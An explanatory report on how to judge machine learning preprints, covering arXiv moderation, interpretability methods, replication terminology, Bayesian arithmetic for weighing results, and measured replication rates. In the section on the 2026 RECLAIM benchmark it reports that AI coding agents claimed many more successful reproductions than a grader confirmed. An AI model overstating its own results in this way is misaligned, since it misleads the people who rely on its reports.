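# How to assess a machine learning preprint: citing papers, author count and independent replication

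## Preprints and claims about what goes on inside a model

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other specialists, called referees, to judge a paper before accepting it. Much machine learning research now reaches readers as preprints, and other researchers build on these papers and dispute them well before any referees report, if they ever do. A reader deciding how far to believe a preprint therefore has to do part of the referees' work, using evidence available to outsiders: the author list, the papers that have since cited it, and other people's attempts to get the same result.

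A preprint's claims are harder to check when they are about model internals, meaning what the numbers inside a model represent or do, rather than about the model's outputs. If a paper reports that a chatbot gets a certain puzzle wrong, a sceptic can type in the puzzle. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that a model can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have planted in its internal state. To check this, a sceptic needs access to that state and must decide what would count as detecting.

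### What arXiv checks

Most machine learning preprints sit on arXiv, a free online server. Volunteer moderators who specialize in the subject screen new submissions before they go up. In *Volunteer Moderators*, its description of the job, arXiv says that moderators "are not referees" and that they typically spend about 10 minutes a day on 10 papers. A minute per paper is enough to see that it belongs in its category and looks like research, but not to check an experiment.

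Moderators also look more closely at papers by new authors. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that a moderator mostly glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. An established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern.

The server has recently become stricter because of the volume of submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, with part of the latest increase due to AI writing and research tools. Authors are now limited to two new papers per month. First-time submitters used to need only an institutional email address, but since 21 January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space,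 2026). Authors who post unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). These rules keep out some fraud and junk, but none of them requires anyone to check whether a result is right.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has made an exception for survey articles and position papers, accepting them only after they have passed peer review elsewhere (*Attention Authors*, 2025). A recent survey in that section has therefore been peer reviewed, although the research papers listed with it may not have been.

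Authors can replace a paper after posting it on arXiv. Each version is numbered (v1, v2 and so on), and arXiv shows the latest by default but keeps the earlier ones online. *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv's help page, notes that even the title and author list can differ between versions. Anyone counting authors or tracing a citation should therefore note which version is open. A citing paper may refer to a v1 whose main claim the authors toned down in v3.

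Authors can withdraw a paper after arXiv has announced it, but they can't delete it. Under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version that gives the reason and has no download, while the full text of earlier versions remains available under a warning banner. The reason is worth reading because a withdrawal needn't mean the paper had an error. For example, authors who merge two short papers into a longer one withdraw the leftover. The absence of a withdrawal is very little evidence that a paper is sound, because the authors would normally have to request one.

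Many preprints eventually appear in a journal or at a conference, but waiting for that version won't settle a claim about a model's internals. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) cites a finding that 77% of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 were eventually published, though that period predates the recent surge and the rate may be quite different now. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two teams, Chughtai's in 2023 and Stander's in 2024, who proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. If the explanations really do compete, referees accepted at least one that was wrong or incomplete.

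### Why much of this work never reaches a journal

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms that a network's internal parts carry out. A search of formal publications finds little of this research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counted 23 publications for 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science database, compared with 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence", the broader field. The first count is too low, because many relevant papers never use the phrase. Still, a reader who searched only formal publications would miss a lot of the research.

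Some researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks publish on their own websites, partly for historical reasons. *Distill*, an online journal built around interactive diagrams, ran an influential series on this subject, called Circuits, from March 2020 to April 2021, and went on hiatus that July. Chris Olah and three colleagues drafted the announcement (Distill, 2021), which said that volunteer editors often spent 50 or more hours on a single article and had burned out. The editors had come to think that most authors would do better to publish on their own websites, where they could move fast and use formats that don't fit in a PDF. They granted that peer review can protect against results that don't reproduce, but doubted how well it catches errors. Five months later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, posted the first paper on its Transformer Circuits Thread,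 a site that builds on the *Distill* series.

Where researchers work can also affect whether they publish in journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the field's agenda paper, has staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit EleutherAI among its authors, as well as academics at Harvard and MIT. A company researcher has less need of a journal article than an academic who is up for promotion, and less patience for a review process that may take longer than the model under study stays in use.

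The resulting web articles vary in how confident their authors are in the findings. Some are long papers with appendices, and others are notes. The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, but people who cite such notes don't always pass the warning on. Scrutiny after posting also varies. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a forum post from people setting up a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment, says that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, while work outside the most popular often lacks deep expert review. Its writers have an interest in promoting their journal, but their description is hard to dispute.

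Working outside the conferences had another drawback. When interpretability researchers began submitting to them, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), specialists in natural language processing complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. One critic, Belinkov, wrote that a paper had ignored about five years of work on its own topic, including direct precedents. A claim that looks new in a preprint may therefore have been studied before under another name, and those older papers are also evidence about it.

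### Weights, activations and the experiments on them

A language model is a long calculation that uses weights, which are numbers learned in training. There are often billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes an input, so they change with every word. For each token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand activations. Researchers treat this list as an arrow, or vector, $h$, in a space with that many dimensions. The experiments that matter most here either read $h$ or change what the network does with it.

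A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They might record the activations $h$ while the model processes a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and find numbers $w$ and $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. They then test the formula on sentences they didn't use to fit it. If it works on those, the activations contain something that separates the two groups.

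A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. To name one, a person or another AI model looks at the texts that activate it most and guesses what they have in common.

The word "candidate" matters because two autoencoders can give quite different lists of what is "in" a model's activations, even for the same text. For the same June issue, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained two sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One worked on single tokens, the other on averages over a whole turn of conversation. They then tried both on a transcript in which an assistant gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 (it's 88). The first autoencoder's top features had to do with arithmetic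 and digits, while the second's top feature had to do with wrong answers to number puzzles. Neither list is wrong, but a paper that printed only the first would leave a different impression from one that printed only the second.

*Steering* changes a model's activations while it runs by replacing the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In the introspection preprint, the researchers made an "all caps" vector by recording the activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting those on a control prompt. When they added this vector during an unrelated conversation, the model's answer mentioned loudness and shouting.

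*Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value, to see what the model can no longer do. Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) keeps track of names. They could set that head's output to zero and count how often the model stops completing "Mary gave John a book, so John thanked" with "Mary".

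Probes and sparse autoencoders, used on their own, can only show that a model's activations correlate with some property of the text. The model may not use that information to produce its answer. Steering and ablation are interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and look for an effect on its output.

A single preprint can contain both experiments that only measure activations and experiments that alter them. In another part of the introspection work, the researchers told a model to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and measured how closely its activations lined up with an "aquariums" vector. That experiment shows that the instruction changes the activations, but not whether the aquarium pattern then affects anything, because the researchers didn't alter the pattern directly. In the all-caps experiment, they did alter the activations directly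 and the model's answer changed, which shows a causal link.

In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This implies that some features researchers can read don't affect behaviour when researchers intervene on them. A claim in an abstract that a model "represents" something may therefore rest only on a probe. A claim that the model "uses" it needs an intervention, and it's worth checking that the paper reports one.

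### Words for repeating a result

A *replication*, in the broad sense, is any attempt to obtain a paper's result again. It can be a *rerun*, which uses the authors' code on their data or model; a *reimplementation*, which uses new code written from the paper's description; or an *extension*, which tests the same claim on other models, on other data or by other methods.

A rerun, a reimplementation and an extension can give different results. If the original code has a bug, a rerun will repeat it and produce the same number, but a reimplementation probably won't. A result can also hold up in both and still be true of only one model, which nobody will find out without an extension to other models. When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't access the activations needed to rerun the experiment, so they have to go straight to an extension on a model whose weights anyone can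 download.

Machine learning papers tend to use "reproduce" for several different things. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, reviewed 101 papers that presented themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found eight different topics. The largest group, at 19.8%, was about how to choose between competing models. Another 16.8% were about whether a different team can get the result with the original code and data, and 15.8% were about whether a different team can get it with different code or data. Raff and colleagues would call the first of these two "reproducibility" and the second "replicability", which covers reimplementations and some extensions. Their own paper uses "adaptability" inconsistently, to mean the original authors trying their code on new data in the table of definitions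 and a different team doing so in the text. It is therefore more useful to check whose code ran, and on which model and data, than to rely on the label a paper uses.

A replication can be independent of the original in its people, code, data, model or method. Hardly any are independent in all of these, so calling one "independent" means little without saying in which respects. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied Anthropic's published method for tracing a model's internal steps to GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model from OpenAI. Goodfire trained its own version of the method's central tool, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The people and the model were new, but the method was deliberately the same, so if the method itself tends to produce a certain pattern, both teams could find that pattern and both be wrong.

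A reader first works out exactly what a preprint claims and how likely the claim was to be true before anyone ran the experiment. The reader then looks at the author list and the papers that cite the preprint. The last step, which takes the most work, is to examine the replications and the errors they might all share.

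## What one study can establish, and why evidence is not proof

The first step in assessing a striking claim is to write it as one sentence that somebody else could test. The sentence should name the model, what the researchers did to it, what they measured and how often the effect appeared. For the first experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, it might be "When researchers add a concept's vector at the right layer and strength, and ask Claude Opus 4.1 whether it detects an injected thought, the model answers yes and names the concept in about 20% of trials." The sentence should also give the rate at which the model answers yes when no concept vector is added, because 20% means little without that comparison.

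A written claim also makes it easier to tell which criticisms matter. *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad*, a forum post by a habitual critic of new papers, argues that every paper has questionable choices if one looks hard enough, and that what matters is whether they invalidate the core claim. If the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results, 20% is probably higher than the same settings would give in new trials, but the claim that the model sometimes names the concept may well hold. The post also recommends that critics check whether they could summarize the paper in a way its authors would agree with.

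### Four forms of a claim

Claims about model internals take roughly four forms. The table orders them by how much they add to what the researchers saw, and shows how each might be worded for the introspection experiment.

| Form | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Opus 4.1 named the added concept in about 20% of trials | Trials and control trials |
| Generality | Language models can name added concepts | Other models and other prompts |
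| Mechanism | A particular circuit detects the unusual activation and produces the answer | Interventions on that circuit, and tests of rival explanations |
| Meaning | The model introspects | A definition, and evidence for each part of it |

The order isn't strict. Researchers can work out a mechanism in one model without knowing whether any other model has it.

An abstract often contains several of these claims. The introspection preprint's abstract first reports that models "can, in certain scenarios," notice added concepts and identify them, and later concludes that "current language models possess some functional introspective awareness". The first is close to an occurrence claim, while the second is about current models in general and how to interpret their behaviour. The abstract then adds that the capacity is highly unreliable, so someone who reads to the end gets a fair picture,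 but someone who quotes only one sentence can make the finding seem much stronger or weaker depending on which one they choose.

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible, but not that models generally do it, which depends on how often it happens and in which models. In this study, the best models failed in about 80% of trials even with well-chosen settings, and all the models came from one company. A case also proves only what was observed, here that the model wrote about loudness after the researchers added the "all caps" vector. Saying that the model *detected* the vector is an interpretation, and one answer could be luck.

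Some parts of a finding may generalize to other models better than others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of small open models. He tested four model sizes, with nine versions of each that differed only in their random seed (the random numbers that training starts from). Such attention appeared in all of them at around 1,000 training steps, but the position of the heads in the network varied a good deal more. It therefore seems safe to generalize that Pythia models develop such a head, but a claim that the head is in layer 3 may be true of only one model.

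A claim to have found "the" mechanism behind a behaviour needs more evidence than a claim that an intervention changes that behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If researchers replace some activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They haven't shown that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may have the same effect. Nor have they shown that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's training.

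Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often authors overstate their findings. They collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with the kind of experiment behind it. In 53.5% of cases the wording could imply more than the experiment supported. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so reading past the abstract doesn't help much.

That figure is uncertain, though. Language models did most of the labelling, and when the main one, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated it with a single fixed prompt and no human help, the rate fell to 41.9%. The labelling rules counted "encodes" among the strongest verbs, but the checklist for authors at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of mere association. If even specialists on this question use the word both ways, a reader can't tell from the verb alone what an author meant. Joshi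 and colleagues also warn against taking the figure as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy.

Claims about meaning depend on definitions as well as data. The introspection preprint sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate, must causally depend on that state, and must not come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. The preprint offers only indirect evidence for this last condition, as its author acknowledges. A sceptic could therefore accept every number in the paper and still deny that the model introspects, and rerunning the experiment wouldn't settle the argument.

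### What a proof settles

A mathematical proof establishes a theorem, given its assumptions, and some claims about model internals have proofs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard language model two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero if training starts from random weights. The proof assumes that the model's components are smooth functions of a certain kind, that training takes a finite number of ordinary steps, and that weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited decimal places.

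Actual models don't meet the last assumption because they store weights and activations with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in restating the theorem. A model with 4,096 activations per token, each stored in 16 bits, has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible activation lists at the last token. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are more than $2^{156{,}000}$ prompts that are 10,000 tokens long, so some of them must produce the same list. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about an idealized model.

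Nikolaou and colleagues looked for such collisions in billions of comparisons on six real models and found none. That is very good evidence that collisions are rare in practice, but it isn't part of the proof.

Researchers can also prove things about one particular trained network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to pick the largest of a few numbers, across 151 random seeds. These networks are tiny, and the task has an exact right answer. A proof that a model "introspects" would need a comparably exact definition of the word, which nobody has.

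Most claims about model internals therefore rest on experiments, and an experiment can only make a claim more or less probable.

### How far one result should move a reader

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$.

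A new result changes the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1. Under Bayes' theorem, such a result should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however impressive it looks.

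Suppose a reader gives a claim a 0.30 probability of being true before seeing an experiment. The experiment has a 0.80 probability of detecting a true effect (its power) and a 0.05 probability of showing an effect that isn't there. If the result is positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the odds rise from 0.43 to 6.9 and the probability from 0.30 to 0.87. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from any measurement of machine learning papers.

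If the researchers could choose among several prompts, layers and metrics, and this freedom raised the false positive rate to 0.30, the likelihood ratio would fall to 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. The same positive result would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to only 0.53, although the paper might look identical to one written without that freedom.

### How flexible choices produce false positives

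A researcher can reach a false positive rate of 0.30 without fraud. If no effect exists and each test has a 5% chance of finding one anyway, seven independent tests have a $1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$ chance of at least one false positive. Many models have dozens of layers to test. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so seven layers don't count as seven independent tests, but a researcher who also varies the prompt and the metric quickly reaches the equivalent of seven.

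In the classic demonstration from psychology, *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations and two real experiments to show how easily ordinary flexibility in collecting and analysing data yields evidence for something false. In one experiment, 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and a standard analysis found that the Beatles song had made people nearly a year and a half younger. In the simulations, a researcher could choose between two outcome measures, collect more data if the first batch showed nothing, and adjust for gender. Together, these options raised the false positive rate from 5% to 30.9%. When the researcher could also drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 60.7%. *Flexibility in reaction time analysis* (Morís Fernández and Vadillo, 2020) found that decisions people regard as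 mere data cleaning could alone raise the rate to 17%.

Studies of language models leave at least as much room for choice, and another attempt costs far less than recruiting another group of students. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could report three models that agree and present this as a robustness check, although most of the other combinations would have given a different result.

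For work on model internals, the most direct evidence comes from Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). He studied circuit discovery, in which software picks out the connections in a network that seem to produce a behaviour. He used GPT-2 Small and the name-completion task with Mary, John and the book. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about how the model does the task. Fewer than half the combinations gave a usable circuit. Among those that did, 73.2% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

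Part of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked which layers were dominant, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the method does find something. The study also covered only one small model and one task. Its 73.2% figure measures how much freedom a researcher has to reach one interpretation or another, and is not a false positive rate. The choice of metric made the most difference, so a preprint that reports a circuit under a single metric deserves some caution.

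A search can also find patterns that arise only by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It describes a similar test on a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. The test measured whether the activations of many components in every layer correlated with the reviewer's opinion in 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove these flukes, so it's worth checking whether a preprint applies one.

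Researchers also have flexibility in grading, since many studies use one language model to label the outputs of another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and several prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. Researchers who chose a reasonable setup in good faith and used the best models would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one.

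The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, settings and planned analysis before they collect the data. Vaccaro proposes a template in which they also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If a preprint has no preregistration, the researchers may have partly compensated by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing it on another, or by reporting the results for every layer they tried.

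### Ioannidis's formula

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, an essay about medical research. It asks what share of positive findings in a field are true. Let $R$ be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the chance of missing a true effect, so that the power is $1-\beta$. Then the share is

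$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

PPV stands for positive predictive value. This is the same odds calculation as before, with $R$ as the starting odds. With $R = 0.43$, power 0.80 and $\alpha = 0.05$, it again gives 0.87.

Ioannidis then adds a bias term, $u$. It is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as positive, for example because they tried several analyses and kept the best one:

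$$\text{PPV} = \frac{(1-\beta)R + u\beta R}{(1-\beta)R + u\beta R + \alpha + u(1-\alpha)}$$

In the illustrative example, a $u$ of 0.26 raises the false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.30. It also recovers some true effects that the experiment would have missed, so the result is 0.55, slightly better than the 0.53 above.

Ioannidis calculated the probability that a positive finding is true for different kinds of medical study, using inputs he chose for each. The result was 85% for a large randomized trial of a treatment with an even chance of working. It was 20% for an exploratory study of disease risks, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and a bias of $u = 0.30$, and around 0.1% for searches through thousands of genes.

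Ioannidis's algebra is sound, and the published objections concern his assumptions. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, called the argument partly circular, because the only types of study whose findings ended up more than 50% likely to be true were those he had started at 50% or more. This happened, they argued, because he treated all significant results alike, whether they passed the threshold barely or by a wide margin, and because his bias term drastically weakens even very strong data. If the bias term $u$ is 0.10, the false positive rate can never fall below 0.10, so no study can have a likelihood ratio above 10.

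Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations accept any threshold and that bias does have this effect. However large and precise a study is, its PPV can't exceed $R/(R+u)$, so it can exceed 50% only if $u$ is smaller than $R$. In the illustrative example the ceiling is 0.62, and more trials with the same freedom to choose would not lift the claim above it.

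More data doesn't cure selective reporting, but a fixed $u$ is too harsh on very large effects, because switching layers can turn a weak result into a barely significant one much more easily than into an overwhelming one. A reader should therefore give more credit to an effect far beyond the threshold, at least as far as flukes and selection are concerned.

Ioannidis also argued that findings are less reliable when many teams pursue the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives in total, but not a higher proportion of them. Who is right depends on which results the reader sees. If five teams run the experiment in the example without bias, and the reader learns only that at least one succeeded, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.65 instead of 0.87. This problem disappears if all five teams publish whatever they find.

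Other critics thought that Ioannidis had assumed too much bias and too few true hypotheses, or objected to dividing hypotheses into true and false when real effects come in all sizes. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, tested the last objection by simulating fields with a continuous range of effects. The probability that a positive finding is true dropped from 85% to as low as 76% for the randomized trial, and from 20% to about 17% for the exploratory study. So the true-or-false simplification makes little difference, and if anything it makes findings look more reliable. Ioannidis's conclusion depends on $R$ and $u$, and his values for medicine don't carry over to machine learning.

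### Choosing a starting probability

The best way to estimate the starting probability of a new claim is to begin with the record of similar claims, which for machine learning means measured replication rates, and then adjust for the particular case. The probability should be above 0.30 if the claim follows from something well established, and below 0.30 if it would overturn several earlier results or if there is an obvious, more ordinary explanation.

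Adding a mechanism to a claim can't make the claim more probable. "A detection circuit makes Opus 4.1 name added concepts" can be true only if "Opus 4.1 names added concepts" is also true. Someone who finds the first claim more convincing than the second has been swayed by the detail.

The number of candidates also affects how likely a finding is to be true. If researchers searched 10,000 features in a model to find one that seems to track deception, the starting probability that this particular feature does was tiny, even if it was quite likely that some feature does. The same was true of each gene in Ioannidis's example.

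It is best to choose a starting probability before looking at the results, and then to try others. The table repeats the illustrative calculation for four starting probabilities, with a power of 0.80.

| Starting probability | After a positive result, false positive rate 0.05 | After a positive result, false positive rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
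| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Suppose two readers initially put the probability that a claim is true at 0.30 and 0.50. If the experiment left the researchers little room for choice, the readers' estimates will end up close together, and they needn't argue about their initial ones. If it left a lot of room, they will still disagree afterwards, and it would be useful to look for a better experiment.

The same arithmetic shows why "unproven" doesn't mean "false". A claim with a probability of 0.53 is unproven but still slightly more likely to be true than not. If a critic shows that an experiment would have come out positive whether or not the claim was true, the claim returns to its starting probability of 0.30, not to zero. Even a negative result from a sound experiment doesn't refute the claim outright. With a power of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a negative result has a likelihood ratio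 of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and lowers the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.08.

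## How often machine learning results hold up when others repeat them

Several teams have tried to repeat machine learning results in bulk, and have reported success rates from under 10% to over 60%. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Some teams used the original code and some didn't. Some spent a few dollars per paper, where others would have needed thousands. A "success" could mean matching one number or most of the claims in a paper. Anyone using one of these rates as a starting probability needs to know what kind of attempt it came from.

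### One researcher and 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017 and succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. He wrote all the code himself. He excluded papers if he had seen the authors' code before succeeding, as well as papers by friends, coworkers and advisers.

A paper counted as a success if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about speed because it depends so much on how carefully someone writes the program, so a claimed 700-fold speedup passed if he got 300-fold. Where a paper ranked its method against others, he wanted at least 90% of the rankings to match. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the paper's. So a success means a competent stranger could build the method from the description and see most of the claimed benefits,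 though up to a quarter of the claims may have failed.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten correlated with successful reproduction. The strongest was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation. He reproduced every paper that took only one reading. This measure is a little circular, since researchers reread a paper when they can't get it to work. Stating the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which researchers choose before training) also correlated with success and is a less circular measure. So did having more tables and fewer equations per page. Raff suspected that tables help because they give an exact number to aim at, which is hard to get from a graph. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

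Raff emailed authors about 50 papers, and the most striking difference in his results was between those who replied and those who didn't. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. He probably wrote mostly when he was stuck, since he reproduced 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the rest. A reply could then supply the missing detail or, as he suggested, give him a reason to keep trying, so the gap doesn't have to mean that silent authors had something to hide.

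Code release, year, venue and number of authors made no significant difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. Raff never used the released code, so he could only find out whether authors who release code also write more complete papers, and apparently they don't.

The 63.5% rate is hard to apply to a new preprint. One person made all the attempts and picked papers that interested him, often for a software library he was writing. Some of the papers described standard algorithms that many people had already implemented, which probably raised the rate. Every paper proposed a new method, and all are too old to cover today's language models.

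Raff failed to reproduce the other 36.5%, usually because of ambiguous notation, a missing step or an unstated setting. He rarely suspected that a result was wrong, so this figure is not a rate of false findings. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure if he had given up after four.

### What coding agents managed in 2026

Nobody is likely to spend six years repeating Raff's study, but AI agents, language models that can write, run and debug code with little supervision, have made it practical to attempt hundreds of papers at once. The most careful of the new projects is *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. For each paper, the researchers set a single number to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on computing time before any agent started. For one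 paper, which proposes a method for adapting an image classifier, the agent had to reproduce an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite photographs.

Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the papers by what their authors had released. In this report's terms, papers in the first two groups need a rerun, and those in the third need a reimplementation.

| What the authors released | Share of the conference's papers | Success rate of the best agent |
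|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code | 13% | 15% (5 of 33) |

The shares come from a larger sample of papers from the same conference. The remaining 10% had no experiments or relied on material that outsiders couldn't get. Four agents tried each paper once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two groups and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third, where DeepSeek's rate was 12%. Weighting DeepSeek's three rates by each group's share gives about 30% for the conference as a whole.

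With so few papers per group, the gap between 41% and 27% could be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's larger drop, from 41% to 12%. This doesn't contradict Raff, because having the code helps an agent that is allowed to run it, even if papers that come with code are no easier to rebuild without using it.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from their logs and saved outputs, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of people who graded the same runs without seeing its scores. The agents' own reports were much less reliable. The agents reported 128 successes in 400 attempts, while the grader found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes where the grader found 10, but DeepSeek reported 19 where the grader found 27.

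### Two projects on ICML 2026

ICML is another of the main conferences, and two groups used agents to try to reproduce its 2026 papers within weeks of each other. One was Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. From 15 July to 2 August, it ran a public challenge in which anyone could have a coding agent try to reproduce an accepted paper and publish a log of the attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part and produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers.

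An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. That is an easy standard to meet, because the project had extracted about 16 claims per paper. Only 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced in full, and 23% had at least one claim that somebody had falsified or contested. A paper can count toward both the 51% and the 23% if some of its claims were verified and others were falsified or contested.

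Abid reports that independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, which may be the most useful of Abid's figures for a reader of replications. That is 11% of all the papers, and presumably a larger share of those that more than one team tried. The teams worked from the same paper each time, so the difference must come from what they did with it. Someone who had seen only one team's log could not have known that another team had found the opposite.

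The second project was an audit by SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. It covered all 168 papers that ICML had picked for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. SAI completed runs for 105 of them, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those 105 papers, and more than 80% in 8.

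程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts of 34 and 8, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. This barely changes the rate (8 papers are 7.6% of 105 and 8.7% of 92). 程's opening claim that "58 of 92 papers can't be reproduced" matters more, because those 58 are the papers below the 40% line, and some of their claims may well have held.

SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning all of a paper's experiments at Google's public prices for cloud computing. The median was about $8,900, but 17 papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. SAI's own spending is not included in these figures. Hardly anyone checks a large paper in full because a full rerun costs so much.

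### Reading the code without running the experiments

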